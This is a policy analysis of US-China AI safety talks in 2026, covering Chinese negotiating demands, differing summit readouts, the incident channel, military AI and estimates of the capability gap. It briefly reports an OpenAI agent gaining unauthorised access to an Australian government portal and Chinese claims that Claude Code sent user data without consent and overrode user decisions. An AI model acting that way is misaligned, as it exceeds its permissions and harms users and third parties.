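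Most of the post attacks Anthropic. It accuses Claude Code, the company's programming tool, of sending user data to remote servers without consent and making decisions that users should make. It says Washington let this happen by weakening an executive order on AI safety before issuing it, cutting the government's access to new models before release from 90 days to 30 and stressing that companies would take part voluntarily. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

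Yuyuan Tantian also wrote that Anthropic spent more on lobbying the federal government in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and gave $40 million to an organisation concerned with AI risks. The company therefore sells models while helping to decide which ones count as dangerous. If Washington adopted such a company's definition of danger and asked China to accept it, Chinese developers would be following rules that a competitor had helped to write. The account therefore called American "control" an attempt to make China accept "an order partly defined by American companies".

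The conflict of interest is real even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere about safety. But the evidence against Claude Code concerns data collection and user permissions, which have little to do with Bessent's stated aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. The post also recounts how Anthropic fell out with the US Defense Department because the company wanted to judge for itself how its models could be used. That dispute fits poorly with the idea of a company and a government designing a world order together.

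Yuyuan Tantian set two conditions:

1. The participants must jointly draw the line between genuine security threats and mere technological competition. The account objected to Americans who call Chinese models a threat because they are cheaper and more open.
2. Washington must first show that safety rules bind its own companies. It should investigate them, make them disclose how they identify users, and have them accept audits by a third party. Only then could the two governments have substantive discussions.

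With the first condition, Yuyuan Tantian also offered that the two countries could jointly test and limit capabilities that might really cause serious harm. Bloomberg's report did not mention this offer. A Chinese official who wanted to sign an agreement on testing AI for biological weapons risks could quote it to defend the agreement.

### What the scholars would accept

Chinese scholars had been publishing milder versions of these terms since May. AI Safety in China, a newsletter that collected several of them, says they help shape the debate but do not reflect official policy.

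Cai Cuihong of Fudan University gave the clearest list of what China should accept and refuse. In *Shared safety responsibility* (2026), which China Daily published during Trump's visit, she wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into reviews and compliance rules that the United States had defined alone. She was open to the two countries using compatible model evaluation formats, agreeing on terms for risks and comparing testing methods. She ruled out intrusive audits of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or training data, and the use of one country's test results as an international standard.

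Under her terms, each government could run the same test on its own companies' models and send the other the results. This would keep the models' weights private but require each government to trust the other to report honestly. Her refusal of intrusive audits is consistent with Yuyuan Tantian's demand for audits of American companies, since the account wanted auditors to examine how Anthropic's software identifies users. Washington could still demand that Chinese companies accept the same auditors, which Beijing might be much less willing to support.

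Xiao came closest to describing the fear of yielding. In *Beyond the AI Race*, she argued that talk of a race makes it hard for politicians in both countries to cooperate "without appearing to concede advantage". She proposed narrow technical exchanges in which the two countries would compare methods for testing models, rehearse accidents together or in parallel, and agree on how to report them. In August she said Washington should also avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of talks. Washington announced its rule on rented chips in November, on the day Trump left for Asia.

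Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the 2024 agreement about human control of nuclear weapons. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) considered a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He proposed that experts go through the steps of deploying and using a nuclear weapon, work out where AI would be dangerous, and look for red lines that both countries could accept. He also wanted Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control, which would make the principle look less like a concession to Washington.

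Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua, set no conditions for Washington. In a People's Daily interview from late July, translated by Pekingnology (2026), he called loss of control the most worrying risk from AI and said that people must not let AI improve itself without human engineers. When the interviewer suggested that China's collective memory was of fearing it would miss a technological revolution, Xue agreed but added that China was now among the leaders, and so had a responsibility to "explore the way forward". He expected little from the United States. His argument about China's responsibility would be useful to a leader who wanted to limit AI, because China would be acting on its own responsibility and would not need to mention an American request.

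The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank that foreign analysts link to China's Ministry of State Security, also warned in a May report that a loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, according to AI Safety in China. It argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards a solution. The same report, *The Great Changes in the World* (2026), says relations between the two countries have entered a "strategic stalemate", which implies that China is not the subordinate party in negotiations.

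Gao Fei, the head of China Foreign Affairs University, went further in the People's Daily. He wrote that after several rounds of intense contest, the Americans had gradually recognised that containing China "does not work" (translated by Tracking People's Daily, 2026). On his account, Washington had agreed to negotiate because its pressure had failed. The more people in China believe this, the lower the chance p that they see an agreement as yielding.

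### A softer tone in the autumn

The mood was worst in mid-September. Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) used its headline to call Amodei's essay a Cold War script aimed at Chinese AI. Chinese strategists have similarly accused leading countries of kicking away the ladder.

On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents. They agreed to set up a channel for such incidents, though Chinese and American accounts of what followed the proposal differ in places. On 1 October Yuyuan Tantian published *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* ("Picking the 'Low-Hanging Fruit' of China-US AI Cooperation", 2026). This time Yuyuan Tantian had interviewed Americans, including a former OpenAI engineer and a California state senator, and it did not repeat the demand that Washington investigate its own companies first.

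The low-hanging fruit were the incident channel and measures to stop terrorists from misusing AI. Xiao told the account that both were in China's interest. It then proposed further steps:

- **Risk grades.** The two countries should agree on what counts as a major risk and as a serious loss of control. The account noted that Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", and that Americans worry more about a catastrophe for humanity while China worries more about harm from AI in everyday use.
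- **Incident reports.** They should settle which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what happens to a side that fails to report.
- **Wider participation.** China should take a full part in setting standards, and more countries should have a voice.

The second proposal is surprisingly strict. It asks for deadlines and penalties that would also apply to Chinese laboratories, which a government would have little reason to request if it only wanted the talks to look friendly. But the account did not define the penalties, and it is easy to propose strict terms before the duty they would enforce has been written down.

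China Daily's editorial of 12 November returned to export controls. According to the newspaper's summary, the talks help both countries manage risks, but Washington contradicts itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. The editorial called for cooperation to come first, with limited competition and manageable differences. Xi used the same phrases to describe relations with the United States after the May summit, so the editorial stayed close to the official line. It did not call for talks to stop until Washington relaxed its controls.

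### Substance and form

Some of these demands concern substance (what each country may have or do), and others concern form (who writes an agreement, when the governments announce it and whether the same duties apply to both countries).

| Demand | Source | Kind | Likely cost to Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls on chips and other technology | China Daily, as a complaint | Substance | Part of its lead in computing power |
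| No inspection of weights or training data | Cai | Substance | Weaker verification |
| Safety, disclosure and audit rules for American companies | Yuyuan Tantian, August | Both | New duties for its companies, small if it wants such rules anyway |
| A jointly drawn line between threats and competition | Yuyuan Tantian, August | Mostly form | Time, and some freedom to label Chinese models a threat |
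| Shared risk grades | Sun; Yuyuan Tantian, October | Form | Time |
| No new restrictions just before talks | Xiao | Form | A delay of a few weeks |

Chips mattered to Beijing, but few people made them a condition for talks. In a collection by the American foreign policy group NCAFP (2026), Shanghai scholar Su Liuqiang listed technology, trade and Taiwan as Beijing's priorities for the May summit. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times (2026), said that what China "truly cares about" includes access to technology and looser export controls. He predicted that Washington would concede neither and that the talks would produce only toothless clauses. Cai told Guancha.cn (2026) that she expected advanced chips to stay off the agenda in the near term. Washington kept export controls out of the September discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*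 (Stanciuc, 2026), but Chinese officials still took part.

Washington can easily meet most demands about form because doing so lowers p without changing what either country gives up. In the earlier example, Beijing refused an agreement at p = 0.5 but accepted it at p = 0.3. If joint drafting did not lower p to 0.3, Washington would have to add something worth 2 to Beijing to get the same result, perhaps by allowing more chip sales.

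American and Chinese scientists could together write the questions for a test of whether AI models can help someone make a biological weapon. American companies would do about the same work as under a test written in Washington, and a critic in Beijing would have trouble calling the test an American order.

An American president who agreed to joint authorship would face accusations of weakness at home for letting Beijing help define dangerous AI. Beijing could also turn a joint definition into a substantive demand by using it to dispute American sanctions on particular Chinese companies. Washington could limit this risk by confining the definition to a short list of capabilities and leaving trade restrictions out of the text.

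### Are these only bargaining positions?

Beijing may never have meant these conditions seriously. Yuyuan Tantian demanded investigations, disclosure and audits on 30 August, and Chinese officials discussed AI with Bessent in Manhattan three weeks later. Nothing suggests that Washington had met the demand by then, and Beijing could drop it without retracting an official statement. Insisting on shared definitions is also a convenient way to stall, since officials can argue for years about what counts as a "major risk".

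The September meeting does not quite prove that the conditions were a bluff, because Yuyuan Tantian had set them for substantive discussion. A person connected with the Chinese negotiating team later told the account that the two sides had mainly exchanged positions because time was short. They planned to discuss specific issues in November.

Some people with no part in the negotiations also distrust American AI companies. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote on his personal blog in September that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI openly and cheaply to everyone (Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He works for a competitor, but he also admitted that he expected AI to surpass his own work within a year, which a propagandist for Chinese AI would be unlikely to write. Bloomberg reports that Chinese officials fear someone could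 use Anthropic's Mythos model to attack China. If so, they have a reason to want a say in the rules regardless of how they appear to the Chinese public.

Washington could learn more by granting only the demands about form. It could offer a jointly written list of reportable AI incidents, with the same deadlines for both countries, and impose no new chip restrictions in the weeks before the offer. If Beijing accepted, authorship and timing had probably been real obstacles. If it asked for chips instead, it had probably been using the demands about form to get more in return. If it accepted the list but never reported an incident, it had wanted the appearance of equality more than the information.

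## American and Chinese accounts of the same AI meetings

Chinese and American officials discussed AI at seven main meetings between November 2023 and November 2026. None produced a joint text. Each government published its own account, known as a readout, and chose what to leave out. If Beijing fears appearing to yield, its readouts would likely omit or soften whatever looks like an American demand.

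### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

President Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. The White House wrote that the talks would address the risks of advanced AI and make it safer, and mentioned them after drugs and military communication. Beijing listed the AI talks first among areas for cooperation but did not say what they were for. On export controls, the White House reported that Biden said he would keep American technology from being used against American security, while Beijing reported that Xi said the controls harmed China's legitimate interests and its people's right to development.

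The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the two governments' accounts. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Washington said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while Beijing said it had objected strongly to American restrictions on its AI industry. Beijing also wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI rules, which Washington did not endorse.

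The Foreign Ministry's department for North America led China's delegation, with the technology agencies in support. Geopolitechs takes this as a sign that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the relationship. The American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department and focused on safety and misuse. The two governments later agreed to hold a second round, but Biden left office before it happened.

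The accounts were closest after Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024. Both governments said that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the two countries should develop military AI prudently. The sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI, although it was written because a machine might make that decision. But the two leaders still disagreed over technology. Biden defended the export controls in the same terms as at Woodside, and Xi criticised "small yard, high fences", the American slogan for strict controls on a few technologies.

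The nuclear statement is evidence against the idea that Beijing cannot accept something Washington has publicly requested. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said that the United States, Britain and France had already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and that he would welcome the same promise from China and Russia. Xi agreed to it six months later. But Dean's request was polite and carried no threat, the promise applied equally to the United States and China, and China gave up nothing it was known to want.

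### May 2026, when Beijing spoke first

On 19 May 2026, Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry announced that Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing to start the AI dialogue. The White House had published a fact sheet on the visit two days earlier, but according to Geopolitechs it had still not formally announced the dialogue.

American officials had described the AI meetings in interviews, in terms that Beijing might have resented. Trump told Fox News that the United States was "leading by a lot" and that Xi had been very surprised by American progress. Trump wanted some guardrails but thought they were hard to agree on while the countries were competing. Bessent said the Chinese were "substantially behind us" and that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Guo mentioned neither an American lead nor non-state actors, and described the countries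 as two major AI powers.

Neither side mentioned export controls in these remarks, though DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments, notes that the controls had been a prominent issue before the trip. Beijing announced the dialogue first, on equal terms, and left Washington to confirm it, although Beijing could have used the American boasts as a reason to keep quiet about it.

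### Two names for one dialogue

The first AI talks under the Trump administration took place in New York in September, a few days before Xi's state visit. They were part of the eighth round of trade negotiations, so China's Commerce Ministry and the US Treasury were responsible for them, rather than the diplomats who had met in Geneva. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Commerce Ministry spokesman listed tariffs, new councils on trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier truce before AI. He did not mention export controls.

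After the visit, each government published a list of results. The AI passages in the two lists are so similar that officials must have agreed on most of the wording beforehand. The American text below comes from ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the Chinese text comes from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

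| | White House | China's Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
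| Warnings | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

Trump now calls AI "super intelligence". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), he thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake and wants all American government documents to use his term. On 25 September he said that Xi had agreed to the change, as Webindia123's *Trump says Xi agreed to his "Super Intelligence" rebranding of AI* (2026) reported. The White House repeated this in its fact sheet late that night.

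Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the first Chinese announcement, came about six hours later and used "artificial intelligence" throughout. When a reporter asked about the American term that day, the Foreign Ministry's spokesperson said that the leaders had discussed AI in depth, and that China took the American position seriously and respected the American usage. The spokesperson added that the technology was still developing, so all parties could keep discussing it and "seek consensus". The ministry did not adopt the new term or deny that Xi had agreed to it. Perhaps Xi said something polite that Trump took for agreement.

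Adopting the name would have been a rare concession that required China to give up almost nothing in money, security or technology. Beijing still avoided it, as one would expect if its leaders did not want to be seen taking vocabulary from an American president. But there are more ordinary explanations. China's five-year plan and its own global initiative both use the term "artificial intelligence", and researchers already use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a system far more capable than people. Even a government unconcerned about its image might have declined a foreign president's suggestion to rename a whole industry.

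Xi came closer to criticising the export controls in person than his government did in its list. According to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, he told Trump on 24 September that the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other. Chinese listeners could take this as a complaint about chips, which Xi did not mention. Sputnik also reported that Trump said AI mattered to the future of humanity and the two countries should keep talking.

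Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Guo, when asked on 28 September whether talks between the two countries would be enough to govern AI worldwide, said the UN should remain the main channel. This was the position China had taken in Geneva, and it reassured developing countries that Beijing would not settle the rules with Washington alone.

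### The incident channel

The incident channel is the most practical result of the September meetings. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Bessent focused on it in the talks before the summit and that some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". He notes that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough to report or what each side would have to disclose. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

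ChinaTechNews illustrates what the channel might be for with an incident in June, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If the portal had been Chinese, Beijing would surely have wanted a warning. Neither text establishes whether Washington would have to give one, how soon, or whether an attack on a third country would also require a warning.

The two names could add to the confusion. The White House uses "SI" to mean AI in general, so for now an "SI incident" and an "AI incident" should be the same thing. But an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could argue that the system was not superintelligent. The two governments could prevent this by agreeing on a short list of examples, and neither would have to give up its preferred name.

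### Guardrails and human control in Shenzhen

By October, officials were discussing whether AI cooperation could be one outcome of the next summit, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two governments did not publish matching texts, so it is much harder to establish what they agreed there than what they agreed in September.

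BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails". Thorbecke quotes Trump as saying "joint guardrails" and notes that he gave no details. On the same day, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He therefore presumably meant the guardrails to apply only to the United States and China.

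China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It doesn't mention guardrails. The AI remark comes after trade and crime and just before Taiwan. Xinhua attributes it to Xi alone, but presents a future action plan for the relationship as agreed by both sides.

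The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on something more specific. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, he said both that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. A drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first rule but not necessarily the second.

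Xinhua includes neither version. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement on military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how the agreement would work more than a week after the summit. The only public basis for the promise is an interview with a treasury secretary, who does not oversee either country's weapons.

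Bessent may have been reporting something Xi said privately, or he may have applied Xi's general remark about human control to the armed forces. The second seems somewhat more likely, because China had refused three international texts on military AI since 2023, and a promise covering "any military decisions" would have been a large change of policy. A narrower statement would be less surprising after Lima, where Xi had accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

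Export controls were again in the background, as Washington had tightened its rules on chips days earlier. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) counts the controls among the disputes that remained. Bessent praised Trump's "very firm line" on chips in the same interview. Xinhua did not mention the controls in its account of the meeting, and the Commerce Ministry complained about the new rule separately.

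During the Biden years, Beijing included its objections to the controls in its accounts of the AI talks. In 2026 it made those objections in other statements instead, even though the controls had become tighter. If Beijing had mainly wanted to show people at home that it was not giving in, it would have had good reason to mention the objections alongside the agreement. It apparently cared more about presenting the summits as successes, or saw no point in raising an issue on which Trump was unlikely to move.

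### The exchange planned for November

It is still unclear whether officials held the exchange they had promised for November. EconoTimes described it as due on 17 November, and Bessent expected it to cover the safety of advanced AI. The leaders met two days later, but neither Xinhua nor AsiaOne mentions a separate session of the AI Dialogue.

The September texts are loose enough for both governments to say they kept the promise. The Korea Times thought the White House probably meant the Shenzhen summit itself by the next exchange. On that reading, a few minutes of conversation between Trump and Xi would have been enough. The American deadline, "by November", is also looser than Beijing's "in November", because a meeting in October would meet it. Sputnik translated the American phrase into Chinese as "before November".

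If officials did miss the meeting, busy schedules, disagreement over the agenda and anger at the new chip rule are all more plausible causes than fear of appearing to yield. Beijing had already announced the date to its own public, so holding the meeting would have revealed nothing new. The second round of talks after Geneva also did not take place while Biden was president.

### What each side gains from its own account

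Separate accounts let both leaders claim an even exchange. After the Washington meeting, Trump could say that Xi had accepted his name for the technology, while Xi could say that he had agreed to a dialogue between equals that used the technology's ordinary name. Trump needed this as much as Xi did. Earlier that month he had dismissed fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, according to ChinaTechNews, so he too could be accused of giving a rival what it wanted.

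In the terms used earlier, Beijing's own account reduces p, the chance that people in China see the agreement as yielding. But if the two accounts differ on what the governments promised, B, the benefit, also falls. Suppose B = 10, K = 6 and A = 10, so that Beijing refuses the agreement at p = 0.5. If separate wording lowers p to 0.2, the expected penalty falls from 5 to 2. If the resulting vagueness reduces B by only 1, the result is 9 − 6 − 2 = 1 and Beijing accepts. If it reduces B by 4, the result is 6 − 6 − 2 = −2 and Beijing still refuses.

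Different names for the dialogue hardly affect what the officials do there, but different accounts of a rule on military AI could matter more. If American commanders believe that China has promised to keep humans involved in every military decision, and Chinese commanders have received no such order, the Americans' false confidence could make a crisis more dangerous.

Separate accounts can reduce p only so far, because people in China can learn what the White House wrote, as the question to the Foreign Ministry about "super intelligence" shows. Koo and Quek found in their experiment that American claims of victory can undo some of the benefit of Chinese ones, so separate accounts work best when Washington's is understated.

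Using words that convey status is another way to make an agreement look even without conceding much. In May the White House wrote that the relationship should rest on "fairness and reciprocity". In September it wrote "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", exactly as Beijing did, presumably because Chinese negotiators had asked for "respect". The White House still called its September fact sheet an advance towards a "Fair and Reciprocal Relationship", leaving out "respect".

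### The same habit in trade

Governments everywhere leave awkward subjects out of their readouts. In May the White House omitted Taiwan from its account of the Beijing summit, while China stressed it, Fox News reported. Comparing AI with trade, which the two countries have bargained over openly for years, can show whether Beijing treats AI differently.

The American items in the September lists come from a Korea Times summary of the White House fact sheet, and the Chinese list is complete.

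| Item in the American account | Who would have to act? | In China's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction | Both | Yes |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | Both | Yes |
| No tolls on international waterways | Neither in particular | Yes |
| Imports of at least 10 million tonnes of American coal a year in 2027 and 2028 | China | No |
| Work on American concerns about rare earth shortages | China | No |
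| Trump's request for more refined petroleum | China | No |
| Working group on barriers to farm trade | Unclear | No |
| The term "super intelligence" | China, since Washington already used it | No |

The American and Chinese accounts differed more on trade than on AI. Beijing repeated nearly everything Washington had written about AI except the name, but left out the coal purchases. There is therefore little sign that AI was especially embarrassing for Beijing in September. Xi called the trade results "mutually beneficial" in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026). At Busan in 2025, Beijing had also published no figure for the soybeans it promised to buy.

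The fear of seeming to yield may still play a part. Beijing published the items that bound both countries and omitted those that asked something of China alone, as a government worried about looking submissive would do in any field. Ordinary diplomatic habit and the fear of yielding may be largely the same thing here, since governments developed the habit partly to avoid embarrassment at home. Washington makes similar omissions. It was Xinhua that reported Trump's assurance in Shenzhen that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence".

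Bessent's rule on military decisions does not fit this pattern. He described it as a promise by both countries, and Beijing had published a similar one after Lima, so it had no obvious reason to hide this one out of pride. Its silence suggests that Xi had not agreed to those words, or that the military did not want them in writing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they did reach an understanding in Shenzhen, American negotiators could propose a one-sentence statement for both governments to publish in Miami, specifying whether the understanding covers every military decision or only major operations.

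## Whether Chinese AI progress makes safety concessions easier or harder

Treasury Secretary Bessent thinks talks with China are possible because the United States leads in AI. He told CNBC in May 2026 that the two governments would not be having "the same discussions" if China were ahead, according to the news site Domino Theory. If he is right, Chinese progress makes a safety agreement harder to reach. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University argues almost the opposite, that China has a responsibility to explore the way forward because it is now among the leaders.

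### Fear, equality or a race

McGuire believes Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind than about terrorists using dangerous models. He argues that as long as they think they can catch up, they will reject any limit that slows them down. In May he put the American lead at eight months, and he thinks tighter export controls could stretch it to 18 or 24. Beijing might then see American AI as such a threat that it would welcome a deal with even modest limits on American systems. He also expects Beijing would keep the deal, for fear that superior American models could detect cheating.

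McGuire expects a larger American lead to raise B, the benefit of an agreement in the earlier inequality, and to lower K, its material cost, because China would have less hope of winning the race. But the further ahead American systems were, the less reason Washington would have to limit them. A deal China signed from such a weak position would also be easy to compare with the unequal treaties. In 1963, China was far behind and had good reason to fear American weapons, yet it rejected the test ban and went on to build its own bomb.

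Other analysts think the pressure itself causes refusals. According to Domino Theory, Triolo wrote that American claims that Chinese AI depends on theft and loopholes will make technical safety talks "harder, not easier". On this view, Beijing sees each new control as confirmation that Washington wants to contain China. A China near parity could sign as an equal, which would lower p, the chance that people see the agreement as yielding.

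Parity could also make Beijing more suspicious. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* says some Chinese observers believe Washington asks for guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when it is large. They would see an American proposal made near parity as an attempt to stop China from overtaking the United States.

Anthropic made a third prediction in a policy memo in May. It argued that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would release products sooner and spend less time making them safe, and both governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A country gives up the most by accepting a limit when it thinks it could win, so K should be high near parity. The argument could be right even though Anthropic used it to support tighter controls, which would also hurt its Chinese competitors.

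Parity may both lower p and raise K. In the earlier example, with B = 10, K = 6, A = 10 and p = 0.5, Beijing refuses. If parity reduces p to 0.2 and raises K to 7, the result is 10 − 7 − 2 = 1 and Beijing accepts. If K instead rises to 9, the result is −1 and Beijing still refuses, even though it no longer has much reason to feel humiliated.

### How many months behind

The most careful estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. It tests models on many tasks, combines the results on one scale and finds when American models reached the same level. It found DeepSeek's V4 model about eight months behind. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai, was about as capable as an OpenAI model from the previous December, a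 gap of six months. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched an Anthropic model from February, a gap of four months.

Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of many tests, calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best public American models at designing the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said China had caught up, the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports. The blogger thezvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that it was at least four months behind and probably six.

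American and British government testers then examined the model's hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In tests on 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which lets the attacker run any code, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

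The gap also depends on whether developers could have prepared for the test. On a public test of fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's own private test, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, they scored 42% and 78%. A Chinese official who reads the public rankings may therefore think China is closer to the United States than it is.

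Percentages are harder to interpret than months. Stanford's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 9% in May and 3% in October, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Unless China fell behind in the spring and then recovered, the two organisations were measuring different things. In blind comparisons in which people choose the better of two answers, Geopolitechs gives the American lead as 27.7 points on the Elo scale, which chess also uses. That means people would prefer the American answer about 54% of the time:

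1 / (1 + 10^(−27.7/400)) ≈ 0.54

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that even an estimate of China's lag in months depends on the method. Suppose American models scored 90 in January and 100 in April, and a Chinese model scores 95 in July. The Chinese model is six months behind if compared with the January model, but three months behind if compared with the April model. Drawing a line between the two American scores gives a lag of 4.5 months.

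The most defensible estimate for the second half of 2026 is that the best public Chinese models are four to eight months behind the best public American ones. They are presumably further behind the models American companies have not released. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China was only two or three months behind, compared with two or three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough. His earlier figure is far above Epoch's maximum of 14 months, so he may be exaggerating how much China has caught up.

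### Computing power and the November rule

The gap in computing power is much larger. McGuire's 2% estimate for 2026 implies a ratio of 50 to 1. The estimate covers only new production, so it is a better measure of how much Chinese companies depend on foreign chips than of how much computing power they have.

Chinese companies have kept up partly by renting American chips abroad and by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Both became harder in 2026. Besides the American rule on rented chips that took effect on 19 November, OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced better safeguards against distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a report based on unnamed sources, describes the expected effects:

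- Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. The safeguards against distillation helped to delay it, and the chip rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later.
- Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely.

Tencent also said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expects slower growth in cloud computing until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

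A slower release schedule can widen the gap. Suppose each new Moonshot model is six months behind at release. Just before the next release, the company would be 12 months behind if it releases every six months, and 18 months behind if it releases every 12. McGuire hopes for an 18-month lead. The gap for the whole country should be smaller, because other companies release models in between. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes dozens of strong Chinese developers that take turns leading.

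Companies can also find ways around a shortage. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs like models three or four times as large. The rule's grace period for existing data centres lasts until about 17 February 2027, and much of the effect will therefore come after that.

### Geneva, DeepSeek and Mythos

McGuire takes China's complaints about chip controls at Geneva in May 2024 as evidence that Beijing uses safety talks to get technology. But that November, while Chinese AI was still behind and the controls were still in place, Xi accepted a statement on human control of nuclear weapons. China gave up little by accepting it, so this doesn't show whether Beijing would accept a real limit.

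In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming, about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which saves computation by using only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text. DeepSeek trained the model to reason at greater length by rewarding it for correct answers to problems a computer could check. The company reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules, and that the final run would have cost about $5.6 million in rented computing. That figure excludes salaries and earlier experiments.

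DeepSeek's R1 model gave Chinese officials a reason to think that American controls had failed. But the controls still constrained the company, whose founder had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Later in 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models still lagged behind the best American ones.

Washington made hardly any safety proposals in 2025, so the year offers little evidence of how a confident China responds to them. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said he had urged Trump's team to continue the AI dialogue and found the team "far more laissez-faire", according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

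That changed after 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and that it would not release the model to the public. It let selected organisations, eventually about 150 in 15 countries, use Mythos to repair their systems. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recount in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that none of these organisations was Chinese and that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. On 24 April a Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda for the Beijing summit.

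Geopolitechs gives two reasons why Mythos would make Washington want an agreement. If the US government reviewed such models before release, American companies would slow down while Chinese ones caught up. And restricting American models would achieve little if terrorists could get equally dangerous ones from China. Beijing had a simpler motive, since an American company had a powerful hacking tool that China could not use or yet match.

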